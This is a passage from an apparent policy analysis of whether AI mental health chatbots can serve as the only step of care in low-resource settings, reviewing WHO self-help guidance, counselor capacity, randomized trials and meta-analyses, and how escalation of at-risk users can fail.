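Evidence from other trials also suggests that care helps less without the counselor. *Effective Components of Collaborative Care for Depression in Primary Care* (2025) pooled data on 20,046 patients to find which parts of team-based depression care help most. The component that includes manual-based psychotherapy and family involvement was most strongly associated with improvement, though the association was small. In MANAS, psychotherapy began at step 2, so a service with only a first step would not have offered it.

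### Self-help and the people behind it

The closest precedent for an AI tool used alone is self-help, in which people work through a structured program on their own. Self-help can be unguided, or it can be guided by a helper who makes brief contact to offer encouragement rather than therapy.

WHO's Step-by-Step program teaches behavioral activation and other techniques through an illustrated story about someone seeking help for depression. People complete five sessions of about 20 minutes each on a phone or computer. *Effects of a WHO-guided digital health intervention for depression in Syrian refugees* (Cuijpers, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Lebanon with 569 displaced Syrians who had PHQ-9 scores of at least 10 and difficulty functioning. Half received Step-by-Step, and the rest received basic information about depression and anxiety and a list of clinics with trained staff.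 The effect on depression was 0.48 SD after treatment and 0.61 SD three months later, which compares well with the lay counseling trials.

Each user of the program also had a helper, who phoned or messaged them for up to 15 minutes a week. Over five weeks, that is up to 75 minutes per person, though WHO's description of its trials might suggest 15 minutes in total. The helpers had backgrounds in psychology or health but no experience of providing mental health care. They had five days of training, had to pass a competency test, and met weekly with a supervising clinical psychologist. Their duties included assessing and referring people at high risk of suicide. The researchers excluded anyone at imminent risk and directed them to a national hotline.

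Even with a helper, many users would have needed a next step. *Correction* (Cuijpers, Heim and colleagues, 2023) replaces a table that had mixed in data from a sister trial. In the corrected table, average PHQ-9 scores fell from 16.3 to 10.8 in the program group and from 16.5 to 13.6 in the comparison group, so the average program user who answered the final questionnaire still had at least moderate symptoms. Only half of the program group answered it, against 63% of the comparison group. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out, the benefit shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.9, which could be due to chance.

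Step-by-Step looks weaker without scheduled support. In a trial of 538 Syrians in Egypt, program users worked alone but could message a helper. *Effects of a self-guided digital mental health self-help intervention for Syrian refugees* reports significant but small improvements in distress and functioning after three months. The two trials used different measures in different countries, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the helpers contributed. Edith van 't Hof, who helped develop the program's manual, writes in *Step-by-Step* (2024) that without guidance the program may be less effective but will reach more people.

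A helper seems to add more when people are more severely ill. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) pooled individual data from 39 trials. Guided programs did better than unguided ones by an average of 0.8 points on the PHQ-9 at the end of treatment. The difference was small for people who started with scores of 5 to 9 and larger for those who started with higher scores. There was no clear difference six or twelve months after people joined the trials, so guidance may speed up recovery more than it changes the eventual result. The case for unattended software is therefore strongest for people with mild symptoms, who are also the most likely to recover without it.

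Self-Help Plus, also from WHO, is a stress management course for groups of up to 30 people. Non-specialist facilitators play recorded audio, and participants follow an illustrated guide. Tol, Leku and colleagues (2020), in *Guided self-help to reduce psychological distress in South Sudanese female refugees in Uganda*, tested it with almost 700 women. Three months after the course, it had reduced distress by about 0.26 SD compared with enhanced usual care. The effect is small, but two facilitators can run a full group, and the course suits people who can't read. *Self-Help Plus (SH+)* suggests using it as the first step in a stepped-care program.

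Even a printed workbook can come with a lot of human help. *Is supported self-management for depression effective for adults in community-based settings* (Murphy, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Vietnam that gave people a workbook based on CBT and a lay coach who visited them at home every two weeks. The coaches had three days of training, and a social worker supervised them in person on two visits. After two months, 26.4% of people in this group were still above the cutoff for probable depression, compared with 42.3% of those who had received only a leaflet and usual care, which often meant no treatment. The trial excluded people with severe depression or suicidal thoughts and referred 13 people with severe depression to hospitals.

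WHO has kept this human contact in its work on chatbots. In a trial with 344 distressed young adults in Jordan, listed on WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* page, participants had ten sessions with a chatbot and five weekly support calls. Most of the evidence for treatment without a therapist therefore comes from programs that still had helpers, usually with supervisors.

### WHO's conditions for self-help

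The guide that WHO published in June 2026, *Psychological self-help interventions*, covers both guided and unguided programs. WHO's conditions concern three things:

- **Staffing.** Guided self-help needs someone to provide brief, regular support. This can be a helper without specialist qualifications, or staff can offer the support during existing appointments. An unguided program needs no helper.
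- **Supervision.** Helpers must have training and supervision. For Step-by-Step, van 't Hof says that supervisors should ideally be mental health professionals with experience of psychological treatment or guided self-help.
- **Referral.** The guide covers user assessment, safety management and referral pathways. Step-by-Step is unsuitable for people at imminent risk of suicide or with severe impairment from a mental, neurological or substance use disorder, so a program needs a way to identify them and somewhere to send them.

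The Centre for Mental Health Law & Policy (CMHLP), an Indian organization that trains community volunteers, summarizes the guide as saying that self-help should be part of a system that includes specialist services and crisis support, not a standalone solution. WHO's web page on self-help also describes it as a way to expand care "within a stepped-care approach".

WHO's *Mental Health Gap Action Programme (mhGAP) guideline* (2025) includes unguided self-help among the formats to consider when offering CBT-based treatment for generalized anxiety or panic disorder, though the recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. The guideline is stricter about alcohol and drug problems, for which it says digital treatments should not replace other kinds.

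Under this advice, an AI tool can work without a helper, at least for some conditions. Using the tool where there is nowhere to refer the people it can't help would be much harder to reconcile with the advice.

### A thousand users and one counselor

Suppose 1,000 people with moderate or severe symptoms start using an AI tool in one district. If half still have at least moderate symptoms when they finish, roughly the share in a trial of an app in Mexico, the district has to find treatment for 500 people.

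If 500 people who have finished with the tool each need six 45-minute sessions with a counselor, that is 4.5 hours per person, or 2,250 hours in total. One counselor who sees clients for 20 hours a week would need about 112 weeks, so the last person would begin treatment more than two years after finishing with the tool.

If another 1,000 people start every year, one counselor could not catch up. Working 46 weeks a year, the counselor has 920 hours, enough for about 204 people, so the waiting list would grow by almost 300 a year. Some people would recover while waiting, and others would decline treatment or give up, as 31% of patients did in the later Goa trial of lay counseling. Still, keeping up with all 500 would take about two and a half counselors, plus someone to supervise them.

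A district with one counselor could use that time in several ways. The table assumes that a fifth of the 500 have severe symptoms.

| Use of the counselor's time | Client hours | Weeks for one counselor |
|---|---|---|
| Six individual sessions for all 500 people still unwell | 2,250 | 112 |
| Six individual sessions for the 100 with severe symptoms | 450 | 22 |
| Six two-hour group sessions for all 500, in groups of ten | 600 | 30 |
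| Fifteen minutes of support a week for all 1,000 tool users, for five weeks | 1,250 | 62 |

The counselor could treat the most severely ill people individually and offer group sessions to everyone else within about a year. That would still be a second step, although a more limited one. Treating people in order of severity rather than arrival would matter a lot, because otherwise someone with a PHQ-9 score of 21 could wait behind hundreds of people who score 10 or 11.

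Guiding all 1,000 users would take more than a year of the counselor's client hours, leaving little time for people who are still unwell. But in Lebanon, people with much less training provided guidance by phone and message, so a district could use similar helpers and save the counselor for treatment. It could also limit guidance to people who start with scores of 10 or more, since they seem to benefit most.

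Another option is to limit how many people start. One counselor can treat about 204 people a year, so if half of the tool's users need a second step, the counselor can support roughly 400 new users a year. This limit would guarantee counseling for those who get in, but it would deny the tool to the other 600, some of whom might have recovered with the tool alone. It makes more sense to let everyone use the tool and tell them how long the wait for a counselor is.

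If there is no counselor, people on the waiting list will never reach the next step. More sessions with the tool may not help them, as the later Goa trial suggested, but a different program might help some. The district may also have a nurse or doctor who can prescribe antidepressants. WHO's guideline allows medication alone for moderate to severe depression only when psychological treatment is unavailable, which would be the case here. MANAS suggests that patients given medication also need follow-up, since free fluoxetine and a positive screening result were not enough at the government comparison clinics.

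The next step can also be a counselor or helper who works by phone from another city, as the Lebanese helpers did. This only solves the problem if the phone staff have enough hours, because a national phone line serving a hundred such districts would have 50,000 people waiting rather than 500.

### Is a first step alone still stepped care?

There is a reasonable argument for offering the tool even where there is no next step. Stepped care has never guaranteed that everyone will recover, and most health services have waiting lists. Someone who recovers at the first step gets the same benefit whether or not a second step exists. Refusing to offer the tool until a district has counselors would leave those people with nothing and wouldn't help anyone else.

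That is an argument for offering the tool, but it doesn't make the arrangement stepped care. Stepped care justifies starting someone on a weaker treatment because the service will notice if that treatment fails and then provide a stronger one. Without a stronger treatment, the second measurement can show a person that they are still depressed, but the service can't act on the result. The rule for severe cases also fails because there is no stronger treatment to offer.

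A tool needs stronger evidence if it is the only step. In stepped care, a first step that helps only 30% of people can be worthwhile, because it leaves the counselor with fewer people to treat. As the only step, the same tool leaves 70% unwell with no further help, so its own effect has to justify using it. A ministry also can't cite the 65.9% recovery rate in MANAS to support a tool that provides only the education in step 1, because that figure includes people who recovered with medication, therapy or a psychiatrist's help.

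A long enough wait for the second step has nearly the same effect as not having one. It is hard to call a service stepped care if a six-week treatment is followed by a two-year wait for a counselor. Services that claim to offer stepped care should therefore publish how many people moved up, how long they waited and how many received treatment. They shouldn't count a referral as complete just because the software displayed a phone number.

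If a district has no usable second step, it would be more accurate to call the tool unguided self-help than stepped care. People could then decide whether to use it knowing that it may be the only treatment they get. Health officials could restrict it to people with milder symptoms, for whom the evidence on unguided programs is most favorable. People with severe symptoms would still need a human provider, even if the nearest one is in another district.

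## How effective are AI tools without a human therapist?

In randomized trials, people with access to an AI tool usually end up a little less depressed than people without one. The effect on anxiety is smaller and less certain. Most of these trials lasted only weeks and compared the tool with a waiting list or reading material. In several of the best-known trials, staff monitored the conversations or stood ready to step in. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that AI tools can help, but weaker evidence of how well they work for people who have no other care.

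### The Mindsurf trial in Mexico

The most useful trial for low-resource settings ran in Mexico in 2025. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, a commercial app with a mood diary, self-assessments and an AI chatbot that uses CBT techniques. The chatbot holds open-ended conversations and directs people to guided exercises.

The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram for women aged 18 to 50 who had no graduate education and a household income below about US$1,435 a month. Applicants had to report at least mild distress on a four-question screen for depression and anxiety, with no upper limit. Of the 1,964 women who joined, 983 got free access to the app immediately, and the other 981 had to wait six months.

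The researchers surveyed everyone after one, two and six months. On an index that combines depression, anxiety, stress and well-being, the women with access scored 0.29 SD better on average across the three surveys. The researchers had named these four outcomes in the trial's public registration, *Digital Mental Health Care* (2025), which makes it less likely that they picked the most flattering results afterwards. Experts had forecast an effect of about 0.13 SD.

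At follow-up, 50% of women with access to the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those waiting for it. That is about one fewer woman with moderate or severe depression for every eight offered the app. Moderate or severe anxiety was also less common among women with access (34% versus 43%). Still, half the women with access had symptoms serious enough to need more treatment.

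Severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common in the app group, a reduction of about a quarter, and severe anxiety was 2.3 points less common. If the chatbot had made many women much worse, these rates should have gone up. But the researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check whether the chatbot had responded badly to particular women. A trial of this size can also easily miss rare harm. Depression was measured with the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about self-harm, so the fall in severe depression is not evidence about suicidal thoughts.

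The women reported all the main outcomes themselves, and they all knew whether they had the app. To check whether this affected their answers, the researchers told a random subset of participants what they hoped the study would show. Those women did not report larger benefits, which suggests that a wish to please the researchers had little influence on the results. At six months, 82% of the sample responded to the survey, and there was no sign that one group dropped out more than the other.

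A bigger limitation is that the women in the sample were comfortable with digital tools and interested in digital support. More than 800,000 people saw the advertisements and about 31,000 clicked on them, and the women who joined had also signed a pledge to take part. Nearly a third of them had seen a therapist in the previous year. A ministry that gave the same app to women who share a phone or rarely use one shouldn't expect the same result.

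Mindsurf also includes light human monitoring. Trained mental health professionals review a portion of the conversations with identifying details removed, and a separate AI system looks for signs of acute distress so that someone can follow up. Most women probably received help only from the software, but the trial didn't test it without these safeguards.

The company sells the app mainly to institutions, for roughly $1 per user per month at scale, so six months of access for 1,000 women would cost about $6,000. If the trial's results held, about 120 fewer of them would have at least moderate depression, at a cost of $50 per case averted. The researchers also estimate that each woman missed about two fewer days of work over the six months, worth $35 at Mexico's minimum wage.

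Even this price could be too high for the poorest governments. If 5% of a country's people used the app for six months, providing it would cost 30 cents per inhabitant, more than seven times what the median low-income country spends per person on mental health in a year.

### Use fell quickly, but the benefit lasted

In the first week, 82% of the women offered Mindsurf used it. That share fell to 56% by week 4, 36% by week 8, and 10% by week 26. Part of the later decline occurred because the researchers limited half of the group to the mood diary after three months. On average, women spent 242 minutes on the app over six months, slightly more than the length of five 45-minute counseling sessions.

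At six months, the women offered the app were still 0.25 SD better off than those on the waiting list. Half of the women offered the app, chosen at random, had kept full access for the extra three months. They used it for 68 more minutes but had no better mental health, sleep or habits than the women whose access had ended. Three months of access to this app seems to have been enough, which would halve the cost.

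Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned useful habits early and kept them up without the app. Women offered the app practiced more of its recommended habits, such as breathing exercises, regular sleep routines and writing down their thoughts. Better sleep and healthier behavior statistically accounted for a third to a half of the mental health benefit. This analysis can't prove the explanation, since feeling better also helps people sleep.

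Usage figures are a poor guide to whether a tool works. High daily use doesn't show that people are recovering, and a tool may have helped people who stop using it after a month. But if the tool is someone's only provider, it can't detect that they are getting worse after they stop opening it. By the end of the trial, nine in ten women were no longer using Mindsurf in a given week, and a separate survey found that about half were still at least moderately depressed.

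### More women saw a therapist

Women with access to Mindsurf were 35% more likely to have seen a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the previous month (about 20% had, compared with about 15% of women without access). The difference was 3 percentage points after one month and 8 after six, and it was concentrated among women who had started with moderate or severe distress. Only four women contacted a therapist through the app's own referral service.

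One explanation Angelucci and colleagues offer is that the app made symptoms more manageable, which made it easier to find and attend therapy. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence against the fear that people who get an app will stop looking for human care, though it doesn't address the worry that governments with an app will stop funding that care.

The extra visits also depended on the women finding therapists they could afford. The researchers assume a price of $100 a month to estimate the cost of the additional therapy. In a district without therapists, the app might create the same demand for therapy, but nobody could provide it.

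Therapy does not seem to explain the app's benefit. The researchers estimate that it accounted for at most 5% of the effect, and women who saw no therapist during the trial benefited about as much as the rest. However, the app influenced who went to therapy, so the women who didn't go were no longer a randomly chosen group, which weakens the second finding.

### Kai and Therabot had staff on call

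In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to face-to-face group therapy, a waiting list, or 12 weeks with Kai, a chatbot that works through a messaging app.

Anxiety fell by about 2.2 more points on the GAD-7 with Kai than with either group therapy or the waiting list. Group therapy therefore did no better than waiting in this trial, so beating it is a much weaker result than beating an effective therapist. On depression, Kai was 2 points better than the waiting list but not clearly different from group therapy. Neither Kai nor group therapy reduced post-traumatic stress more than waiting did.

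Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes the gains from Kai, a conversational AI, as modest. The differences between groups were still present three months later, but by then about 35% of each group had stopped responding. The researchers see Kai as "an adjunct or early intervention tool".

Reichman University's press release about the trial, *Therapy at your fingertips*, gives more favorable numbers. It reports that 58% of the Kai users who began with clinical levels of anxiety ended in the healthy range, but it gives no figure for the other two groups. It also reports that 61% of users kept using Kai for all 12 weeks, which is high for an app. The university ran the trial with Kai's maker, and a human support team was available day and night. Kai alerted the team when it detected acute distress or risk, so that someone could intervene immediately.

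Therabot had even closer monitoring. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes the 2025 trial, in which Heinz and colleagues gave 106 American adults access to this generative chatbot for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. The participants had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, and the gap was about the same four weeks later. The effect on anxiety was large, at 0.84 standard deviations.

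These are the best results of any trial described here, but staff reviewed every reply after Therabot sent it. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 users would need about 2,600 such interventions. About 27% of the participants were already receiving treatment, and around 60% had a university degree.

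### Chatbots with less human backup

Results are weaker in trials where people had a smaller role. *Effectiveness of a chatbot in improving the mental wellbeing of health workers* reports a trial in Malawi, one of the few from a low-income country. The researchers randomly assigned 1,584 health workers to use Vitalk, a scripted chatbot, for eight weeks or to receive links to online resources. Depression scores fell 0.7 points more on the PHQ-9 with Vitalk than with the links. Anxiety scores fell 0.4 points more on the GAD-7, but the anxiety difference could be due to chance.

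Most people would find it hard to notice an improvement of less than one point on a 27-point scale. The result is also uncertain because only 511 of the 1,584 participants completed the anxiety questionnaire at both the start and the end. If people who found Vitalk useless were more likely to drop out, the true effect could be even smaller. The participants were health workers, who have more education and better access to care than most of the people an AI tool would need to reach in Malawi.

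*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a therapy chatbot does better than plain ChatGPT. The trial recruited English-speaking adults online, mostly from the United States and Canada. For three weeks, 44 of them had structured sessions with ChatMind, a generative chatbot built for solution-focused therapy; 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them; and 43 received no intervention.

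Depression scores on the PHQ-9 improved by 0.47 SD more with ChatMind and 0.44 SD more with ChatGPT than with no treatment. Neither tool showed a clear benefit on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and well-being. ChatMind did not clearly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and 39% of people completed all nine of its sessions, compared with 62% for ChatGPT.

With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 SD between the two chatbots. It also used versions of ChatGPT from late 2024 and early 2025, and recruited from the general public rather than people seeking treatment. Still, a charity that pays for a specialized tool should ask for evidence that the tool is better than a free chatbot.

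Two other trials found no benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy. Over 12 weeks, average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it. The researchers randomized only 76 people and lost contact with 30 of them, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect. Its recruitment figures may be more informative, since only 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part. The Mexican women had volunteered by clicking on an advertisement, but a clinic that offers a chatbot to everyone on its waiting list may find that most people decline.

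*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the second trial, in which American researchers randomly gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities either a generative chatbot about maternal health or a monthly children's book. After 12 months, depression and anxiety scores were almost the same in both groups. The chatbot was not a therapy tool, and the researchers did not select people for distress, so many participants may have had little room to improve. The trial is still a reason not to assume that general health chatbots improve mental health as a side effect.

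### What the pooled results show

At least seven recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, cover mental health chatbots. Some trials appear in more than one of them, so their findings are not fully independent. Researchers also still rarely test whether these chatbots work. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) cites a review of 160 chatbot studies in which only 16% of the studies of chatbots built on large language models tested whether symptoms improved.

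The largest meta-analysis, by Sohn and colleagues, includes both scripted and generative chatbots (SmarterArticles also summarizes it). *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled only trials of chatbots that deliver CBT, and eight of its ten trials used scripted ones. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes only generative chatbots, as does a newer analysis of 20 trials described in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026).

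The remaining three are narrower or older. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers only depression, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarizes earlier reviews, including a meta-analysis of 18 trials.

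In the table, positive numbers mean that chatbot users did better than the comparison group.

| Meta-analysis | Trials | Depression (SD) | Anxiety (SD) | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues, in SmarterArticles | 39, all types | 0.31 | 0.28 | 35 trials had a high risk of bias |
| Generative chatbots, in Yesil | 20 | 0.21 | 0.14, not significant | 14 trials had a high risk of bias |
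| Zhang and colleagues | 14, generative | 0.30 for all symptoms together | (included in the figure for all symptoms) | The effect in a new setting could fall between −0.85 and 1.67 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10, mostly scripted | 0.40 | 0.03, not significant | Few and mostly small trials |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features* | 11 | 0.46, not significant | – | Results differed greatly between trials |
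| University students | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | 0.41 | 0.44 | Very few trials, with inactive or minimal comparisons |
| Earlier meta-analysis, in *The use of chatbots as interventions* | 18 | 0.26 | 0.19 | Most treatments lasted eight weeks or less |

Average effects on depression range from about 0.2 to just under 0.5 SD, with the larger analyses toward the lower end. The estimate for generative chatbots is 0.21 SD, but under a stricter statistical method the data are also compatible with no effect. For anxiety, some analyses find a small benefit and others find none.

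Sohn and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the depression trials, so the true average is probably somewhat lower than 0.31 SD. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. According to SmarterArticles, a 2024 review by Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at three months. The Mexican result is more encouraging because the benefit was still present after six months, but it comes from a single app.

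The analyses also disagree about whether generative chatbots work better than scripted ones. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which generative chatbots reduced depression more. The newer figures suggest the opposite, with an effect of 0.40 SD in Yuan and colleagues' mostly scripted trials and 0.21 SD in the 20 trials of generative chatbots. Yesil concludes that health systems risk paying extra for language models when simpler software works as well.

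Neither conclusion is reliable, because the trials differed in much more than their software. Zhang and colleagues' review includes a chatbot for an English-speaking course and one that helped explain knee surgery to patients, and there is no reason to expect either to work like therapy. Five of Yuan and colleagues' ten trials compared the chatbot with a book or e-book, while other reviews rely more on comparisons with waiting lists. Reviewers can also classify the same comparison differently. Yuan and colleagues list the Malawian control group as a waiting list, although those health workers received links to online resources.

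The clean way to compare scripted and generative chatbots is to randomize people between two versions of the same chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a trial in which Woebot's developers did this with 160 American adults. Half used the scripted version and half used a version with generative elements, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. The trial lasted only two weeks and was mainly about safety and user experience, so it was unlikely to show which version treats depression better.

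In a low-resource setting, this uncertainty slightly favors scripted tools, because their results for depression are at least as good and a clinician can check every message they could send. But according to Yesil, generative chatbots seem to hold people's attention better and come across as more empathetic, which could matter where no one is there to encourage people to continue.

### What a waiting list inflates

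The people waiting for Therabot improved by 4.2 points on the PHQ-9 in eight weeks. In a study with no comparison group, the same improvement among users would have counted as evidence that the chatbot works.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 users of Ash, a generative chatbot, and found that their depression fell by 0.93 SD over ten weeks. That is about three times the benefit in the Mexican trial, but the study had no comparison group. It also left out anyone who never completed a follow-up questionnaire, and two of its four authors worked for Ash's developer. Even in this favorable sample, the researchers classified 48% of users as non-responders.

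A waiting list is a much better comparison than none, but it still makes the tool look more effective than it is. People who get a chatbot know they are receiving something new and expect it to help. They may also get more attention from the researchers. Therabot users, for example, received daily prompts to chat. People on the waiting list get none of this, and some may be disappointed or delay seeking other help because they expect treatment soon. Since participants know which group they are in and rate their own symptoms, all of these differences can affect the results.

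Hull and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.28 SD for the placebo effect of digital treatments, which is close to the average benefit of chatbots in the larger meta-analyses. Much of that average benefit could therefore come from having any plausible app at all, although the figures may not be directly comparable.

Results against active alternatives are mixed. In the meta-analysis of university students, chatbots did better than inactive or minimal comparisons but showed no reliable advantage in two comparisons with another conversational program. However, Yuan and colleagues' average effect of 0.40 SD for depression includes several trials in which the comparison group had a self-help book.

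Where people would otherwise get no care, a waiting list is a reasonable comparison, and someone who feels better partly because they expected to is still better off. But a ministry that adopts the tool would also have to provide any reminders used in the trial, since some of the benefit may have come from them.

### Comparisons with human helpers

None of these trials compared an AI tool with supervised lay counselors, which is the comparison a ministry would most need. Kai's trial included a human treatment, but it didn't reduce anxiety.

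*Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 124 parents in Hong Kong to a chatbot or a telephone line staffed by nurses. The average depression score fell from 5.1 to 3.7 in the chatbot group and from 5.5 to 4.8 in the nurse group, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The researchers describe the chatbot as comparable to the hotline.

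The trial is poor evidence for that claim. Most of the parents had few symptoms to begin with, and a third of the nurse group didn't complete the second questionnaire. The chatbot drew on a database about COVID-19 vaccination, government rules and health care procedures, so it was not much like a therapist. Participants filled in the second questionnaire right after the conversation, too soon for a score based on two weeks of symptoms to show an effect.

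Without a direct comparison, people tend to compare averages from separate trials, even when the trials used different control groups. Mindsurf's 0.29 SD is an improvement only over waiting for the app, while the 0.32 SD for lay counselors in poorer countries is mostly an improvement over usual care. The counselors' patients had also typically come through clinics or home visits rather than social media advertisements. Angelucci and colleagues make a closer comparison with short group programs led by lay people for women in Mexico and India, which improved mental health by 0.2 to 0.4 SD. These similar results make an app worth testing against a counselor, but they don't show that it could replace one.

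### Has any trial tested an AI tool as the only provider?

A full test would enroll people who were ill enough to need treatment and had no other care, give them software that worked without staff monitoring it, and follow them long enough to show whether they stayed well. The table shows how the main studies compare.

| Tool | Comparison | Participants and known exclusions | Last measurement | Known human backup |
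|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf | Access after six months | Mexican women with at least mild distress; no graduate education or higher incomes | 6 months | Staff reviewed some conversations, with follow-up on signs of acute distress |
| Kai | Group therapy, waiting list | Distressed Israeli students aged 18 to 35 | 3 months after the 12-week program | Support team available day and night |
| Therabot | Waiting list | US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | 8 weeks | Staff reviewed every reply |
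| Vitalk | Links to online resources | Health workers in Malawi | 8 weeks | None known |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT, no treatment | English-speaking adults; nobody in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | None known; the app directed people in crisis to helplines |
| Wysa | Waiting for therapy without the app | London patients referred for talking therapy | 12 weeks | Patients were due to see a therapist |
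| Maternal health chatbot | Children's books | Pregnant women and new parents in the US | 12 months | None known |
| Hong Kong chatbot | Nurse hotline | Parents, mostly with few symptoms | Immediately afterwards | Phone calls to participants at risk |
| Ash | None | US adults with scores of 10 or more; nobody with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts | 10 weeks | Clinicians checked flagged sessions |

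The trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT had the setup closest to using an AI tool as the only provider. No participants were receiving psychiatric treatment, and the software handled crises by showing a helpline. But the participants were members of the public in rich countries, and the researchers followed them for only three weeks. The trial in Malawi tested a chatbot in a country with very few specialists, but its participants were health workers, and two-thirds of the data were missing.

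Mindsurf comes closest in its participants and length. About 15% of the women waiting for the app had seen a therapist in the past month, so most of the sample had little or no professional care at any one time. For them, the app may well have been the only treatment. But they lived in a middle-income country where some people could get therapy, and the company had staff who could respond to signs of danger.

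Many people are already using such tools without this kind of evidence. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* describes Friend First Aid, a Ukrainian Telegram chatbot that follows a fixed decision tree and doesn't use AI. It has reached more than 100,000 people since the second day of the full-scale Russian invasion, which shows that a simple tool can spread quickly in an emergency but not whether its users recover. *Enhancing Mental Wellness in Kenyan Adolescents and Young People* describes a chatbot that researchers in Kenya are developing with and for young people. The first study will last two months without randomization and will leave effectiveness to later research.

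## Can the tool recognize danger and get someone to help?

In the trials with the best results, staff were ready to step in when a user was in danger. If an AI tool is the only provider, its makers need another way to get help to someone who is suicidal, losing touch with reality or living with an abuser. Escalation means passing a person who is at risk or not improving to someone who can do more. It has four steps and can fail at any of them.

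The tool has to detect the risk. Some people write that they want to die, but others only hint at it, and people in a manic or psychotic episode may not think anything is wrong. The tool also receives no information about someone who has stopped using it.

The tool has to judge how serious the risk is, because a passing wish not to wake up calls for a different response than a plan for suicide tonight. If it underestimates the danger, the person faces it alone. Treating every dark thought as an emergency wastes staff time, and users may learn to keep such thoughts to themselves.

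The warning has to reach a person in time. It won't if the tool shows a phone number for the wrong country, the user never calls, or an alert arrives at 2 a.m. in an inbox that no one reads until 9.

The person the tool alerts also has to be able to help. A counselor in another city who doesn't know the user's name or village can do little except talk, and a nurse who can visit may have no psychiatrist to call.

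Failures at the four links compound. If each link works 90% of the time, only about 66% of people in danger get effective help (0.9⁴). Nearly all published tests of chatbots measure how well they notice and judge risk and what they write in response. But in a low-resource setting, the more likely failure is that the warning doesn't reach anyone who can act on it.

### How lay staff manage risk in Kenyan schools

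The Shamiri Institute, a nonprofit in Nairobi, runs a four-week group program in secondary schools, led by 18- to 24-year-olds with 10 hours of training. *Implementation of a School-based Risk Management Protocol* (Kahi, Memba and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened at 149 public schools when a student seemed to be in danger. Six of the seven authors work for Shamiri, and the seventh sits on its board.

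A group leader who notices signs such as withdrawal or trauma refers the student to a caseworker. Caseworkers have some earlier mental health training and take a further seven-week course. The caseworker asks about five kinds of danger: suicide and self-harm, substance use, bullying, maltreatment or neglect, and sexual abuse. The student is then placed in one of three tiers based on the answers.

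| Risk level | Share of confirmed cases | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | Safety plan and brief psychological treatment |
| Moderate | 36% | The same, plus referral to an outside service; staff tell the guardian and the school where appropriate |
| High | 22% | As for moderate risk, with a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist managing the case |

Of 76,855 students, group leaders flagged 977, and caseworkers enrolled 222 of those in the protocol. A clinical expert reviewed all 222 files and agreed with the caseworker's risk level in 78%. Agreement was above 80% for low-risk and high-risk cases and 72% for moderate ones. About three-quarters of the errors were overestimates of the danger, and the expert judged that 23 of the students were not at risk. Fidelity to the protocol averaged 4.13 out of 5.

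That 78% is a reasonable benchmark for judging risk, though the expert read the caseworkers' notes without meeting the students and so could not catch a danger the notes left out. There is no equivalent benchmark for noticing risk, because nobody assessed the 76,000 or so students whom the group leaders did not flag. Critics of AI tools who compare a chatbot's measured misses with those of a human service should keep in mind that nobody has counted the human service's misses.

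Shamiri has an advantage in connecting students with help because the caseworker already works in their school and a licensed professional supervises her every week. Care outside the program was much harder to arrange. Only 7 of the 199 confirmed cases ended with a referral to an outside mental health service, including 5 of the 43 high-risk cases. Three more high-risk students went home with instructions to get treatment before returning to school.

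Telling someone in authority can also harm the student. More than half of the caseworkers who answered a survey raised concerns about how schools handled sensitive cases, and one described students who feared staff would expose and shame them. Three of the cases ended in suspension or expulsion.

By the end, 60% of the high-risk students had moved to a lower tier and no student had moved to a higher one. The study had no comparison group and 28% of outcomes were unrecorded, so it can't establish that the protocol caused the improvement. Still, it shows that lay staff can run such a protocol across many schools when caseworkers and clinicians support them.

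### Judging urgency from one message

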